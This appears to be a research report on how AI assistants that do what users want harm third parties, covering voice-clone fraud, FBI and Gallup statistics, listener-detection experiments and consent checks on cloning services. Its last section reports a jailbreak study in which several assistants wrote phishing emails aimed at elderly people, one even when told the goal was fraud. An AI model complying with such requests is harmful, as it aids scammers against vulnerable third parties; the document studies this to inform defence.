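# Harm to third parties by AI assistants that do what their user wants

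## Who an assistant serves and who else it can harm

AI assistants are programs that write text, make images and speech, look things up and carry out tasks at a user's request. Much of the work on making them safe focuses on the user, including whether the assistant understands the request, answers truthfully and stops where it should. But people also use assistants to defraud, impersonate, stalk and harass others, and to make fake nude pictures of them. The victims have often never used the program, and it often worked as its user hoped. These cases raise the question of whether the hardest problems in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, lie in serving the user well or in conflicts with people the assistant does not serve.

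In an invented case, one company trains a speech model, and another licenses it and builds a phone app that reads any text aloud in any voice, given a short recording. A man uploads half a minute of a student talking in a public video. He types a message in which the student says he has crashed a car, needs $6,000 for a lawyer tonight and begs his grandmother not to tell his parents. The app reads it in a frightened voice that is recognisably the student's. The man plays the recording to the grandmother over the phone, and she pays.

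A stranger used the student's voice to take the grandmother's money. Neither the student nor the grandmother had ever used the app, and nothing in it malfunctioned.

### Principals and everyone else

The company that trained the speech model is the developer. The business that built the app is the operator, and it sets the model's standing instructions. The man is the user, and the grandmother and the student are third parties. One firm can fill several of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot, so "provider" here means whichever company offers the tool to the user, whether or not it trained the model. Companies' own terms vary. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, a "developer" is a customer who builds on OpenAI's models, which this report calls an operator.

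"Principal" comes from economics and law, where it means someone who hands a task to an agent to carry out on her behalf. For AI systems, it means a party whose instructions the system should act on. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists three kinds of principal, in roughly descending order of trust: Anthropic, operators and users. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, its main authors, distinguish principals from third parties, whose interests, but not instructions, carry weight. A non-principal, then, is a person who is affected by what the system does but has no standing to instruct it.

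Anthropic's examples of non-principal humans are people in the conversation. When Claude translates for someone, the person who wanted the translation is a principal and the other speaker is not. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. The grandmother, by contrast, never sees the exchange between the man and the app, and the model's only information about her is a line of text that begins "Grandma".

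### What intent alignment leaves out

Whether the app counts as aligned depends on the definition. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed an influential one in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018): an AI system A is aligned with a person H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). It concerns only motive. An assistant that buys apples for H in the mistaken belief that H likes them is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. An assistant that causes a bad side effect out of ignorance is still aligned too. Christiano deliberately left out the question of which goals are right, because a broader definition would include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. He also admitted that "trying" and "what H wants" are both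 hard to pin down for software.

If H is the man with the phone app, then H wants the grandmother to believe the message and pay. An intent-aligned assistant tries to bring that about, and a more capable one does it better. Christiano's definition doesn't take the grandmother's interests into account, but this doesn't refute it, because he did not offer it as a full account of good behaviour.

The single-principal problem is how to get a system to do what one party wants. The multi-principal problem is how a system should act when the people it serves or affects want different things. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller complained that alignment researchers tend to picture either a single user or the whole of humanity, and overlook the cases in between. He imagined a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager,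 a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. He also imagined a system that gives tactical advice to an army platoon, whose lieutenant, sergeants and soldiers all have their own agendas, with enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians nearby. The difference that matters for fraud is that the robot is there to serve everyone in the household, while the platoon's system is not there to serve the civilians. Miller remarked that its design might or might not represent their interests.

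The usual label therefore fits the grandmother badly, though some writers stretch it to cover her. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026) argues that alignment is always relative to a principal, so a system can be aligned for one party and misaligned for another. His principals include both "shareholders", such as users and the companies that build and profit from the system, and "stakeholders", the people it affects. He expects the most consequential misalignment to occur where the two groups are distinct. On his usage, the phone fraud is a conflict between two principals, while on Anthropic's narrower usage it is between a principal and an outsider.

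The narrower usage is better here because developers already have procedures for handling disagreements between principals. OpenAI's "chain of command" puts its own rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards the operator in a genuine conflict with a user, with exceptions that include significant harm to third parties. The grandmother has no rank in either ordering, so if an AI agent had placed the call and she had told it to hang up, her words would not have counted as an instruction.

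The developer can still protect the grandmother's interests. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They should follow the chain of command, and the rules at its top forbid some kinds of harm. Askell and Carlsmith leave more to the model's judgment. They want Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients ask for but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Under either design, the grandmother's conflict with the user becomes a conflict between two principals, a developer who forbids fraud and a user who wants it. This protects her only if the developer has written such a rule, the model follows it and the user cannot remove it. She may have no such protection with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and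 run it without the developer's supervision.

The fraud differs from Miller's household in a second way. The parents and the teenager may each have a fair claim on the robot, and somebody has to decide how to weigh them, whereas nobody needs a theory of fair compromise to choose between a swindler and his target. But the app lacks the information to tell fraud from honest use. A daughter who wants to hear her late father's voice in a family film uploads the same kind of clip as the swindler and types much the same kind of text. Requests that honest and malicious people make in the same words are called dual-use requests, and the difficulty they add to the multi-principal problem has little to do with clashing values.

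### The thesis in its strongest form

The argument for putting outsiders at the centre of alignment rests on two claims. The frequency claim is that user-directed harms are common, where a user-directed harm is one to a third party that the user asked for or knowingly used the output to cause. The difficulty claim is that these harms stay hard to prevent even when the assistant serves its user perfectly, so that solving the single-principal problem would leave them where they are, or make them worse. If both claims hold, and if failures to serve the user are rarer or easier to fix, then the hard part of alignment lies with the people an assistant does not serve. (Economists would call the grandmother's loss an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction that causes it, and some formal work separates direct alignment, with the operator's or user's goals, from social alignment,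 with the goals of everyone affected.)

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec sorts risks into misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. An assistant that deletes every file when the user says "clean up my desktop" has a misaligned goal, and one that gives the wrong dose of a medicine has made an execution error. With harmful instructions, the assistant causes harm by doing as it is told. OpenAI called these cases "particularly challenging" because helping the user conflicts with preventing harm. This judgment carries some weight because it comes from people who write rules for models, but they did not measure the difficulty. The category also includes users who ask for help hurting themselves, so it is broader than the harm to third parties discussed here.

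OpenAI has since reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026). Faithfulness to human intent comes first and harm minimization second. The value called care includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists a new taxonomy of risks among the changes but finds the philosophy much the same, so the tension between the user's wishes and other people's safety probably remains.

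The best objection to the thesis came early, in a reply to Miller's post. The commenter wrote that it is fine to align a traffic-light system with its buyer, but that the system to worry about is one a research lab builds with no buyer in mind, knowing it will have a huge effect on the future. Someone who holds this view can grant that swindlers use voice apps every day and still think the hard problem is the lab's system. Miller told another commenter that if researchers focused on the easy cases, alignment with one person or with all of humanity, they would miss dangerous conflicts between people, groups and states that powerful AI could make worse.

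### Sorting an incident

An incident counts as user-directed harm when the user wanted the outcome, the system delivered all or a usable part of it, and a third party bore the loss.

The phone fraud clearly counts as this kind of harm. A less obvious case comes from OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), in which a person claims to run a small shop and asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI's ideal response is to answer. If the person is a thief and uses the list to steal from a shop, the incident also counts, because the answer helped him do what he wanted and the shopkeeper lost stock, even though nothing in the request revealed his intent. OpenAI classed such cases as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", a distinction that other writers dispute.

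Suppose a chatbot tells its user the wrong dose of a medicine, and she falls ill. She wanted the right dose and didn't get it, and she was the one harmed, so the incident fails on every question. It may well be more serious than the stolen stock, but it is a single-principal failure rather than a case of harm to a third party.

Sometimes an assistant harms a third party through an error, without any user wanting the harm. For example, a chatbot invents an accusation against a named person, and the user passes it on in good faith. Counts of "harm to others from AI" that include such errors will overstate how much harm assistants cause by doing what their users want.

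What the user wanted also affects how much blame the assistant deserves. Askell and Carlsmith hold an assistant to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what someone told it to do, and they treat direct harm as generally worse than harm that passes through another person's free choice. In their comparison, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. In user-directed harm, the user has always asked for the help and usually carries out the harm himself, so the assistant tends to be judged more leniently on both counts, even though the grandmother has still lost $6,000.

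### What would count for and against

A large number of victims isn't enough to support the frequency claim, because assistants handle so many requests that even a tiny rate of fraud or wrong doses harms many people. The claim needs a count, made on similar terms, showing that user-directed harms hurt more people or cost more money than other failures, such as assistants misleading their own users, agents exceeding their instructions, and accidents nobody wanted. Such a comparison is hard to make fairly. Police forces, banks and consumer agencies routinely record fraud, while a user who acts on a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong. Someone deceived by a cloned voice may not know that software made it, and someone deceived by a human mimic may wrongly blame software. Victims' complaints seldom identify the tool used, and providers' logs seldom show whether a request led to a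 loss.

Swindlers were phoning grandparents before they had voice models. Askell and Carlsmith include the difference an assistant's help actually makes among the factors that determine how much weight to give a potential harm. The same factor applies when weighing evidence of harm. A fraud that would have failed, or cost too much to attempt, without AI is stronger evidence than one in which AI was merely present.

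Cases support the claim that this harm is hard to prevent when a provider made a serious effort and the harm continued, or when the measures that stopped swindlers also turned away the daughter with her father's recordings. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and its rate counts among the drawbacks of any safeguard. If the voice app's operator instead began requiring speakers to read out a consent sentence before the app would copy their voices, and fraud fell sharply while honest customers stayed, then prevention was easy and the operator had not bothered, which is a different kind of failure. Even so, one provider's success would prove little if the swindlers had moved to another app.

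The difficulty claim is weakest in its clause about serving the user perfectly. An assistant that understands its users very well can more easily notice that one of them is a swindler, so progress on the single-principal problem could provide part of the protection outsiders need. The assistant would still need a reason to refuse the swindler, which has to come from the developer's rules or from values trained into the model. If better understanding does help protect outsiders, newer models, which understand their users better, should refuse more of the fraudulent requests without refusing more of the honest ones.

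## Complaint records and surveys on AI-assisted fraud

Governments count fraud more carefully than any other user-directed harm, so this report tests the frequency claim there first. Americans who lose money online can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The FTC announced 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025, up from 2.6 million and just over $12 billion the year before. Its announcement had no separate figure for AI, but the FBI published one.

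### The FBI's first count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints "AI related", or about 2.2%. They account for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or about 4.3%. The AI breakdown was new, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), so there is no earlier year to compare it with.

Investment fraud accounted for most of the money lost. The table lists the types of crime with the largest AI-related losses. It also includes extortion and harassment, which drew many complaints but involved little money.

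| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | All losses of this type | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
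| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $122 million | 2.4% |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $28 million | 5.2% |
| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise targets companies that make wire transfers, typically through a message or call that seems to come from a chief executive or supplier and asks for a payment. Confidence fraud covers any scheme that exploits affection, including calls from a supposed relative in trouble. The FBI put losses to these "distress" calls, in which scammers can use a cloned voice, at just over $5 million. That is less than 1% of total AI-related losses, although these calls are the fraud most people associate with voice cloning.

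The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes rather than from AI making fraud more lucrative. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, and it makes up a much larger part of the AI-related complaints. Excluding investment fraud, the average loss was roughly $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for the rest.

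Financial loss is also a poor measure of some of these harms. The FBI applied the AI label to 214 complaints about crimes against children, with combined losses of under $10,000.

### What the label covers

The FBI classes a complaint as AI-related when the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This includes complaints in which the scammer used a voice clone and those in which the victim merely suspects one. It also includes complaints about scams in which AI was only part of the sales pitch. Someone who pays for a trading robot that doesn't exist, or buys shares in a fictitious AI company, will naturally mention AI when complaining, even if the scammer never used it.

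This matters most for investment fraud, where AI is an obvious product for fraudsters to pretend to sell. The FBI describes real uses of AI in such schemes, including chat programs that carry on thousands of different conversations and fake videos of celebrities endorsing an investment. But it does not divide the $632 million between schemes that used AI and schemes that advertised it.

The figures for a smaller category, intellectual property and counterfeiting, also look odd, perhaps for a similar reason. Only 63 AI-related complaints account for $10.1 million, more than a third of all losses in that category. Some may be complaints against AI companies for copying someone's work, which wouldn't involve a user harming a third party.

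The totals are also inexact. The FBI assigns each complaint to one of 26 crime types, so the AI-related rows for those types should add up to the AI-related total. They add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which leaves out nearly 8,900 complaints and $95 million. The number of AI-related complaints that involve cryptocurrency also differs between tables, at 7,623 in one and 8,712 in another. The FBI warns that its labels can change as investigations proceed, which might explain some of these discrepancies.

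The FBI noted that investment fraud as a whole cost over $8 billion, and took the gap between that and the $632 million linked to AI as evidence that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the gap doesn't show it, because it would be the same if most investment swindlers had not used AI at all.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can count the many victims who never complain. Gallup published *United States of Scams* in June 2026 in partnership with the Stop Scams Alliance, which brings technology, telecommunications and finance companies together to fight scams. The funders were JPMorganChase, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Match Group, the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group, Meta, Navy Federal Credit Union, Netcraft and Somos. Several of them have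 an interest in who is blamed for scams, since scammers reach victims through phone networks and social media and collect the money through banks. It is harder to see how that interest would have raised or lowered the AI figure, and Gallup presents the findings as its own.

In January and February 2026 Gallup asked 5,173 adults, from a panel built to represent the whole country, whether a scammer had deceived them or someone in their household out of money in 2025. About 6% said it had happened to them personally, which Gallup scaled up to 15.1 million victims. To estimate the total loss, it multiplied the share of adults who were victims (5.8%) by the adult population (267 million) and by their average loss ($4,371):

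0.058 × 267 million × $4,371 ≈ $68 billion

The average loss is the least certain part of the estimate. Half of the scams in the survey cost $500 or less, and a few cost tens of thousands of dollars, so the result depends heavily on how many of these large losses happened to be in the sample. Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

Gallup also asked the 472 respondents whose household had lost money which features on a list the scam had included. Of these respondents, 12% (roughly 57 people) selected AI or a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake picture, video or recording of a person. Gallup's margin of error for this group is 5.2 percentage points, which would put the true figure between about 7% and 17%.

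### Why the two counts disagree

Twelve per cent of 15.1 million victims is about 1.8 million people, some eighty times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI. The comparison is rough because the 12% includes scams on other members of the household. Much of the gap must come from under-reporting. Gallup found that victims reported only 13% of scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Among those who told nobody official, 75% thought that reporting wouldn't get their money back, and 58% weren't sure where to report. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* reports that Lois Greisman, an FTC official, also described reported losses as a fraction of the real ones.

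But under-reporting can't fully explain the difference. If victims of AI scams were as likely to complain as everyone else, AI's share would be about the same in both counts, but it is 12% in one and 2.2% in the other. Victims are more likely to report large losses. Gallup found that victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, compared with 20% of those of $2,000 or more. AI-related complaints to the FBI involve larger losses than average, so this pattern should, if anything, have raised AI's share of FBI complaints.

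Part of the remaining difference comes from how the two organisations collected the information. Gallup showed every respondent a list that included AI, while the FBI's label depends on AI coming up in the complaint. Someone who wonders whether a voice was fake might tick a box but not mention it in a complaint. Gallup also counted only scams in which the victim lost money, whereas the FBI's million complaints include phishing emails, threats and data breaches, many of which cost the complainant nothing.

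Both counts rely on victims, who may not know whether AI was used. Gallup let respondents decide whether AI was involved and warned that it can be hard to detect, and experiments with cloned voices support this. Respondents can miss AI that was used or suspect AI that wasn't, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 12%.

Multiplying the $68 billion by the 12% gives a valid estimate of Americans' annual losses to AI scams, $8 billion, only if AI scams cost the same on average as other scams. Gallup did not make this calculation. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes, including $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about 7.1 times the corresponding FBI totals. The AI estimate therefore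 seems to be the FBI's $893 million multiplied by a general allowance for under-reporting, and it adds no new evidence about AI.

Corrections for under-reporting vary a good deal. After correcting its own records, the FTC estimated $196 billion in losses for a single year, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026). That is nearly three times Gallup's estimate and well above the top of its interval, although the two cover different years. Because estimates of total fraud losses are so uncertain, any dollar figure for the part that involves AI deserves little confidence.

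### A cloned chief executive

In November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan announced charges against three men over one of the largest alleged voice-clone frauds so far. Prosecutors say the scheme took more than $129 million from companies between July 2024 and February 2026 (ABC News, *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs*, 2026). The men are awaiting extradition from Europe, and no court has tested the allegations.

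According to prosecutors, the fraud began when someone posing as the chief executive contacted an employee and asked for help with a confidential deal. On calls, the conspirators used AI to imitate the executive's voice or image. The fake executive then told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were supposedly working on the deal. The conspirators also posed as the lawyers, and one of them eventually told the employee to wire the money.

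The six losses that prosecutors itemised range from $2.7 million at a bank in Rhode Island to $11.6 million at a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. The other four victims were two hospital systems, a mutual fund company and a pet food company. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) puts the combined loss at about $31.9 million, which leaves three-quarters of the alleged total publicly unexplained. The money went to accounts in nine countries, and the conspirators converted it to cryptocurrency. Prosecutors accuse two of the men mainly of laundering it.

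Very little is known about the tool the conspirators used. The Justice Department's announcement attributes the imitations to "super intelligence", which news organisations took to mean AI. It does not name a product or explain how the imitation worked, according to Bot Mutiny. The conspirators could have used a commercial voice-cloning service, an open-weight model on their own computer or a program that changes a speaker's voice during a live call. The provider of a commercial service could have refused or closed an account, but the provider of an open-weight model probably could not have.

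The case also gives some idea of how much the complaint records miss. The alleged $129 million is more than four times the $30.3 million that the FBI recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025. The periods differ and some victims were outside the United States, but the two figures are hard to reconcile unless some of the American companies never complained to IC3, or complained without mentioning AI. An employee who believed he was talking to his boss might report only that somebody had impersonated the boss.

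### When AI is present but may not have caused the loss

Even if every detail of the indictment is true, AI accounted for only part of the fraud. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the men allegedly kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call", with lines meant to persuade employees not to discuss the deal with colleagues, which is an old confidence trick. An ordinary accomplice could have played the outside lawyers, because an employee who had never spoken to them would not have known their voices. If AI made a difference, it was most likely in cloning the executive's voice, because the employee might have noticed a stranger's.

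Fraudsters took $3 billion through business email compromise in 2025, according to FBI records, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 1% of that amount. Unless the records miss nearly all the AI involved, most of these frauds succeeded without it. In the cases that did involve AI, nobody can say how many of the companies would have paid anyway.

A cloned voice probably matters more in a family emergency. In October 2026, scammers cloned the voice of a California woman's daughter and took $5,400 from the mother in a fake kidnapping that lasted five hours, according to 105.5 The Beat's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026). A marketing professor interviewed in Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026) argues that a familiar voice lowers our defences. If the professor is right, the clone made the mother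 more likely to pay. But panic and hours on the phone would have done so too, and their effects can't be separated in a single case.

In investment fraud, AI may do more to increase the number of people swindlers reach than to make swindlers more persuasive. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. If a chat program lets each worker handle ten times as many conversations, the additional victims result from the use of AI, even if its messages are no more convincing than the workers' own. To measure this effect, researchers would need to know how many people the same enterprises defrauded before and after they adopted AI. Complaints don't contain that information, because each victim sees only their own conversation.

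### How common it is, and whose tools

The records support a modest version of the frequency claim. Fraud that involves AI, or seems to, produces tens of thousands of complaints a year in the United States and probably affects far more people. It is a small share of all fraud, between 2% of cases (FBI) and 12% (Gallup).

These sources measure what share of fraud involves AI, but testing the claim that harms users intend outnumber the other harms AI systems do would require knowing what share of AI's harm is fraud. IC3 collects reports of crime, and a person who loses savings by following a chatbot's mistaken advice has no crime to report. Gallup also asked only about losses to a scammer.

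These data also don't show whether a mainstream assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude was involved. Victims hear a voice or read a message but can't tell which program made it. Gallup asked about all AI and deepfakes in a single item, and the FBI's label covers both chatbots with safeguards and voice models without any. A single fraud may also use several tools. A swindler could ask an assistant with safeguards to polish a routine-looking payment request, then clone the executive's voice with software that doesn't refuse any requests. Establishing which provider could have stopped him would require matching the victim's complaint to his account, and the police see his prompts only if they seize a computer or obtain the provider's records.

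## Experiments on cloned voices and AI-written scams

Unlike police reading a complaint, researchers in an experiment know which voices and messages came from software, so they can measure how often people fall for them. They can also ask an AI tool for something harmful and record whether it complies, but these tests don't measure how often scammers make such requests.

### From a recording to a cloned voice

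Voice-cloning software typically has two parts. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes them as an encoder, which turns a recording into a numerical representation of the voice, and a decoder, which applies that representation to new text or to someone else's speech. Researchers call the representation a speaker embedding, and it reflects how a person sounds rather than what they said. Developers train the software on many other voices beforehand, so it can imitate a new one without further training. A few seconds to a few minutes of audio is enough, according to *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023).

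Researchers use embeddings to compare voices too. They treat two lists, a and b, as arrows and calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) represented each voice as a list of 192 numbers and compared the lists to find a similar-sounding partner for each of 220 American speakers. The average similarity within these pairs was 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher numbers mean more similar voices.

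A video of the student in the invented phone fraud yields the same numbers whether or not he agreed to the copying. A recording of him talking about something else doesn't show whether he gave the user permission, so the provider has to look for other evidence. It can, for instance, require the speaker to read out a consent sentence, then check that the voice matches the recording and the words match the sentence. A match suggests that the speaker took part, but not that he knew what the user would do with the clone. The check also excludes a daughter who wants her late father's voice for a family film, because he can't record the sentence.

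### Whether listeners notice

Barrington and colleagues cloned all 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a service that offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices were artificial. In another, 300 listeners heard single clips, half of them clones, and said whether each was real or AI-generated.

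In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) also used ElevenLabs. They asked listeners in the UK to label 40 real voices and 40 clones as human or AI-generated, then repeated the experiment with new listeners and added 40 generic AI voices, which don't imitate anyone. Tang and Groh (2026) collected the largest and newest set of judgments in *VIPBench*. They played listeners pairs of recordings of 100 public figures and made their clones with another commercial product, Cartesia's Sonic 3.

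| Experiment | Listeners | Answer counted | Clones | Real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, pairs | 304 | "Same person" | 83% (median listener) | 100% (median listener) |
| Tang and Groh, pairs | 1,290 | "Same person" | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues, single clips | 300 | "Real" | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | "Human" | 58% | 62% |
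| Lavan and colleagues, with generic voices added | 50 | "Human" | 70% | 72% |

Comparing pairs of recordings comes closest to the grandmother's problem, since she wants to know who is calling rather than whether software made the sound. In both experiments, listeners accepted a clone as the original speaker somewhat less often than they accepted a second real recording. But they mistook two different people for one much less often. The median listener did so 11% of the time in Barrington and colleagues' experiment and 26% of the time in Tang and Groh's. Acceptance rates for both clones and real recordings were lower in Tang and Groh's experiment, probably because they took their real recordings from separate interviews and podcasts, where one person can sound quite different from one day to the next.

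Single clips gave less consistent results. Barrington and colleagues' listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones, which is better than guessing but below the 70% to 80% accuracy that earlier researchers found with less advanced cloning. Lavan and colleagues' listeners could hardly distinguish clones from real voices. Lavan and colleagues may have made better clones, because they gave the software about four minutes of each speaker, whereas Barrington and colleagues gave it only two short recordings. Lavan and colleagues also removed breaths and background noise from every clip, including the real ones, which would have taken away some clues.

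Convincing clones also made listeners doubt real people. In a study by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged the same 40 recordings of real people to be human 81% of the time when the alternatives were generic AI voices, but 62% when the alternatives were clones. A grandson who really is in trouble might therefore find it harder to convince his grandmother.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used generic AI voices in short scam scripts, such as a call about bank fraud. Their 22 listeners judged 16 clips as AI or human and were right only 37.5% of the time. People who hear no difference should score about 50%, so a score this low suggests that the listeners did hear a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Bhatti and colleagues instead interpret the result as an inability to tell the voices apart. The study used only two AI voices and two human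 readers, so the low score may have been caused by something peculiar to those four, such as people sounding stiff when they read out scripted "ums".

Other recent results are mixed. In a preregistered study, *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that listeners distinguished real from AI-generated voices significantly better than chance. Brief training may not help much, though. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that training changed listeners' brain responses to AI speech but did not make them better at identifying it.

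None of these experiments reproduces a scam call to a grandmother in a cloned voice she knows. Her years of hearing the real voice should help her, since Tang and Groh cite earlier research showing that people match unfamiliar voices much less accurately than familiar ones. In 78% of their own trials, the listener did not recognise the speaker. But the grandmother hears a frightened voice over the phone, and nobody has asked her to compare it with anything.

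Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, asked the public about calls like this, and Brookman (2025) described some of the answers to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. One New York grandmother thought the caller sounded exactly like her grandson, but he called her "Gramma" and her grandson always says "Gramma Beth". Another person in New York went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 and refused to believe the teller who said it was a scam. These people chose to send in their stories, and nobody established that AI had made the voices, so the answers are weak evidence of how common such scams are. They do suggest that a caller with a convincing voice can still be exposed by getting personal details wrong.

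### Consent checks on commercial products

Consumer Reports examined six free or cheap products in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment it announced in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. According to Brookman, they succeeded easily with four of the products. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to copy the voice. Descript and Resemble AI required a specific spoken phrase. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript opened accounts for anyone who supplied a name, an email address or both, which would make a swindler hard to trace.

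Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so its result doesn't mean that two-thirds of the market lacks a consent check. But the news outlet Proof found much the same when it examined eight platforms in 2024. Senator Margaret Hassan cited both tests in letters to four voice companies (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She asked ElevenLabs, among other things, how many unauthorised clones it detected before generating the voice and how many only afterwards. Figures like these would be more informative than a list of safeguards, because they would show how often users try to clone voices without permission and how often the company stops them.

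ElevenLabs told Axios that it blocks clones of celebrities and public figures and uses both automated and human reviews to find violations (*Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers*, 2026). Lovo, Speechify and VEED did not immediately respond. Biometric Update had earlier reported that customer screening, a "voice CAPTCHA" and the blocking of hundreds of public figures' voices were already in place at the time of the Consumer Reports test, so they were not added in response. Blocking famous voices also doesn't protect the student, whose voice only people who know him would recognize.

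Speechify seems to have changed its process since Consumer Reports found no technical check. By July 2026 it was asking users to read out a script. But the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for the FTC and state attorneys general, alleges that this step is ineffective and that Speechify still relies on users ticking a box to confirm consent. The students cloned the voices of one private person and one public figure. They also had the service read out typical scam messages, including one from a grandchild asking for bail money, and it did not restrict the wording. These are allegations by an advocacy group that wants regulators to act, though a regulator could easily repeat the test.

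Consumer Reports recommends that companies automatically block audio containing phrases common in scams. This could also block legitimate audio, because a playwright or a bank making a training video about fraud would need some of the same phrases.

These tests are weak evidence that the problem is hard. Two of the six companies already required a spoken phrase in 2025, so at least a partial safeguard was available, and the other four had not adopted it. That looks more like neglect than a hard problem. However, nobody has measured how much fraud the phrase prevents, and scammers Descript turned away could have moved to one of the other four. Consumer Reports gave the FTC a petition, signed by more than 75,000 people, asking it to hold voice-cloning companies accountable, according to Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud*.

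### Phishing emails to older volunteers

Unlike most voice apps, text assistants are trained to refuse some requests. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested whether six of these assistants would write phishing emails, which try to lure the reader into clicking a harmful link, and whether older people would click. Two Reuters journalists collaborated on the study, and one helped recruit and interview the volunteers.

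Each assistant received 40 requests, in four groups of ten, for messages aimed at older people, and another AI model judged whether it had complied. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 complied least. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's v3.1 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one group. The requests in one group mentioned no crime, so an assistant could reach 70% there just by writing messages that might have been for a novel. But in an example that Heiding and Lermen reproduce, the user said the aim was to scam people for money, and Meta's assistant wrote the email without objecting.

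In the trial, 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California each received one to three AI-written emails. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on a link, about one click for every 22 emails. Meta's assistant got 8 clicks from 91 emails, Grok 3 from 83, Claude 1 from 22, DeepSeek none from 40 and GPT none from 33. These samples are too small to rank the assistants. DeepSeek's true click rate, for example, could be as high as 9%, the rate for Meta's emails.

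Heiding and Lermen describe the twelve as "compromised", but the link they clicked only led to a page explaining the study. Nobody lost money, and some might have stopped if the page had asked for a card number. One of the twelve, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank refused the payment. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which Heiding and Lermen think made them more cautious than usual. It could also have made them more willing to open whatever they were sent.

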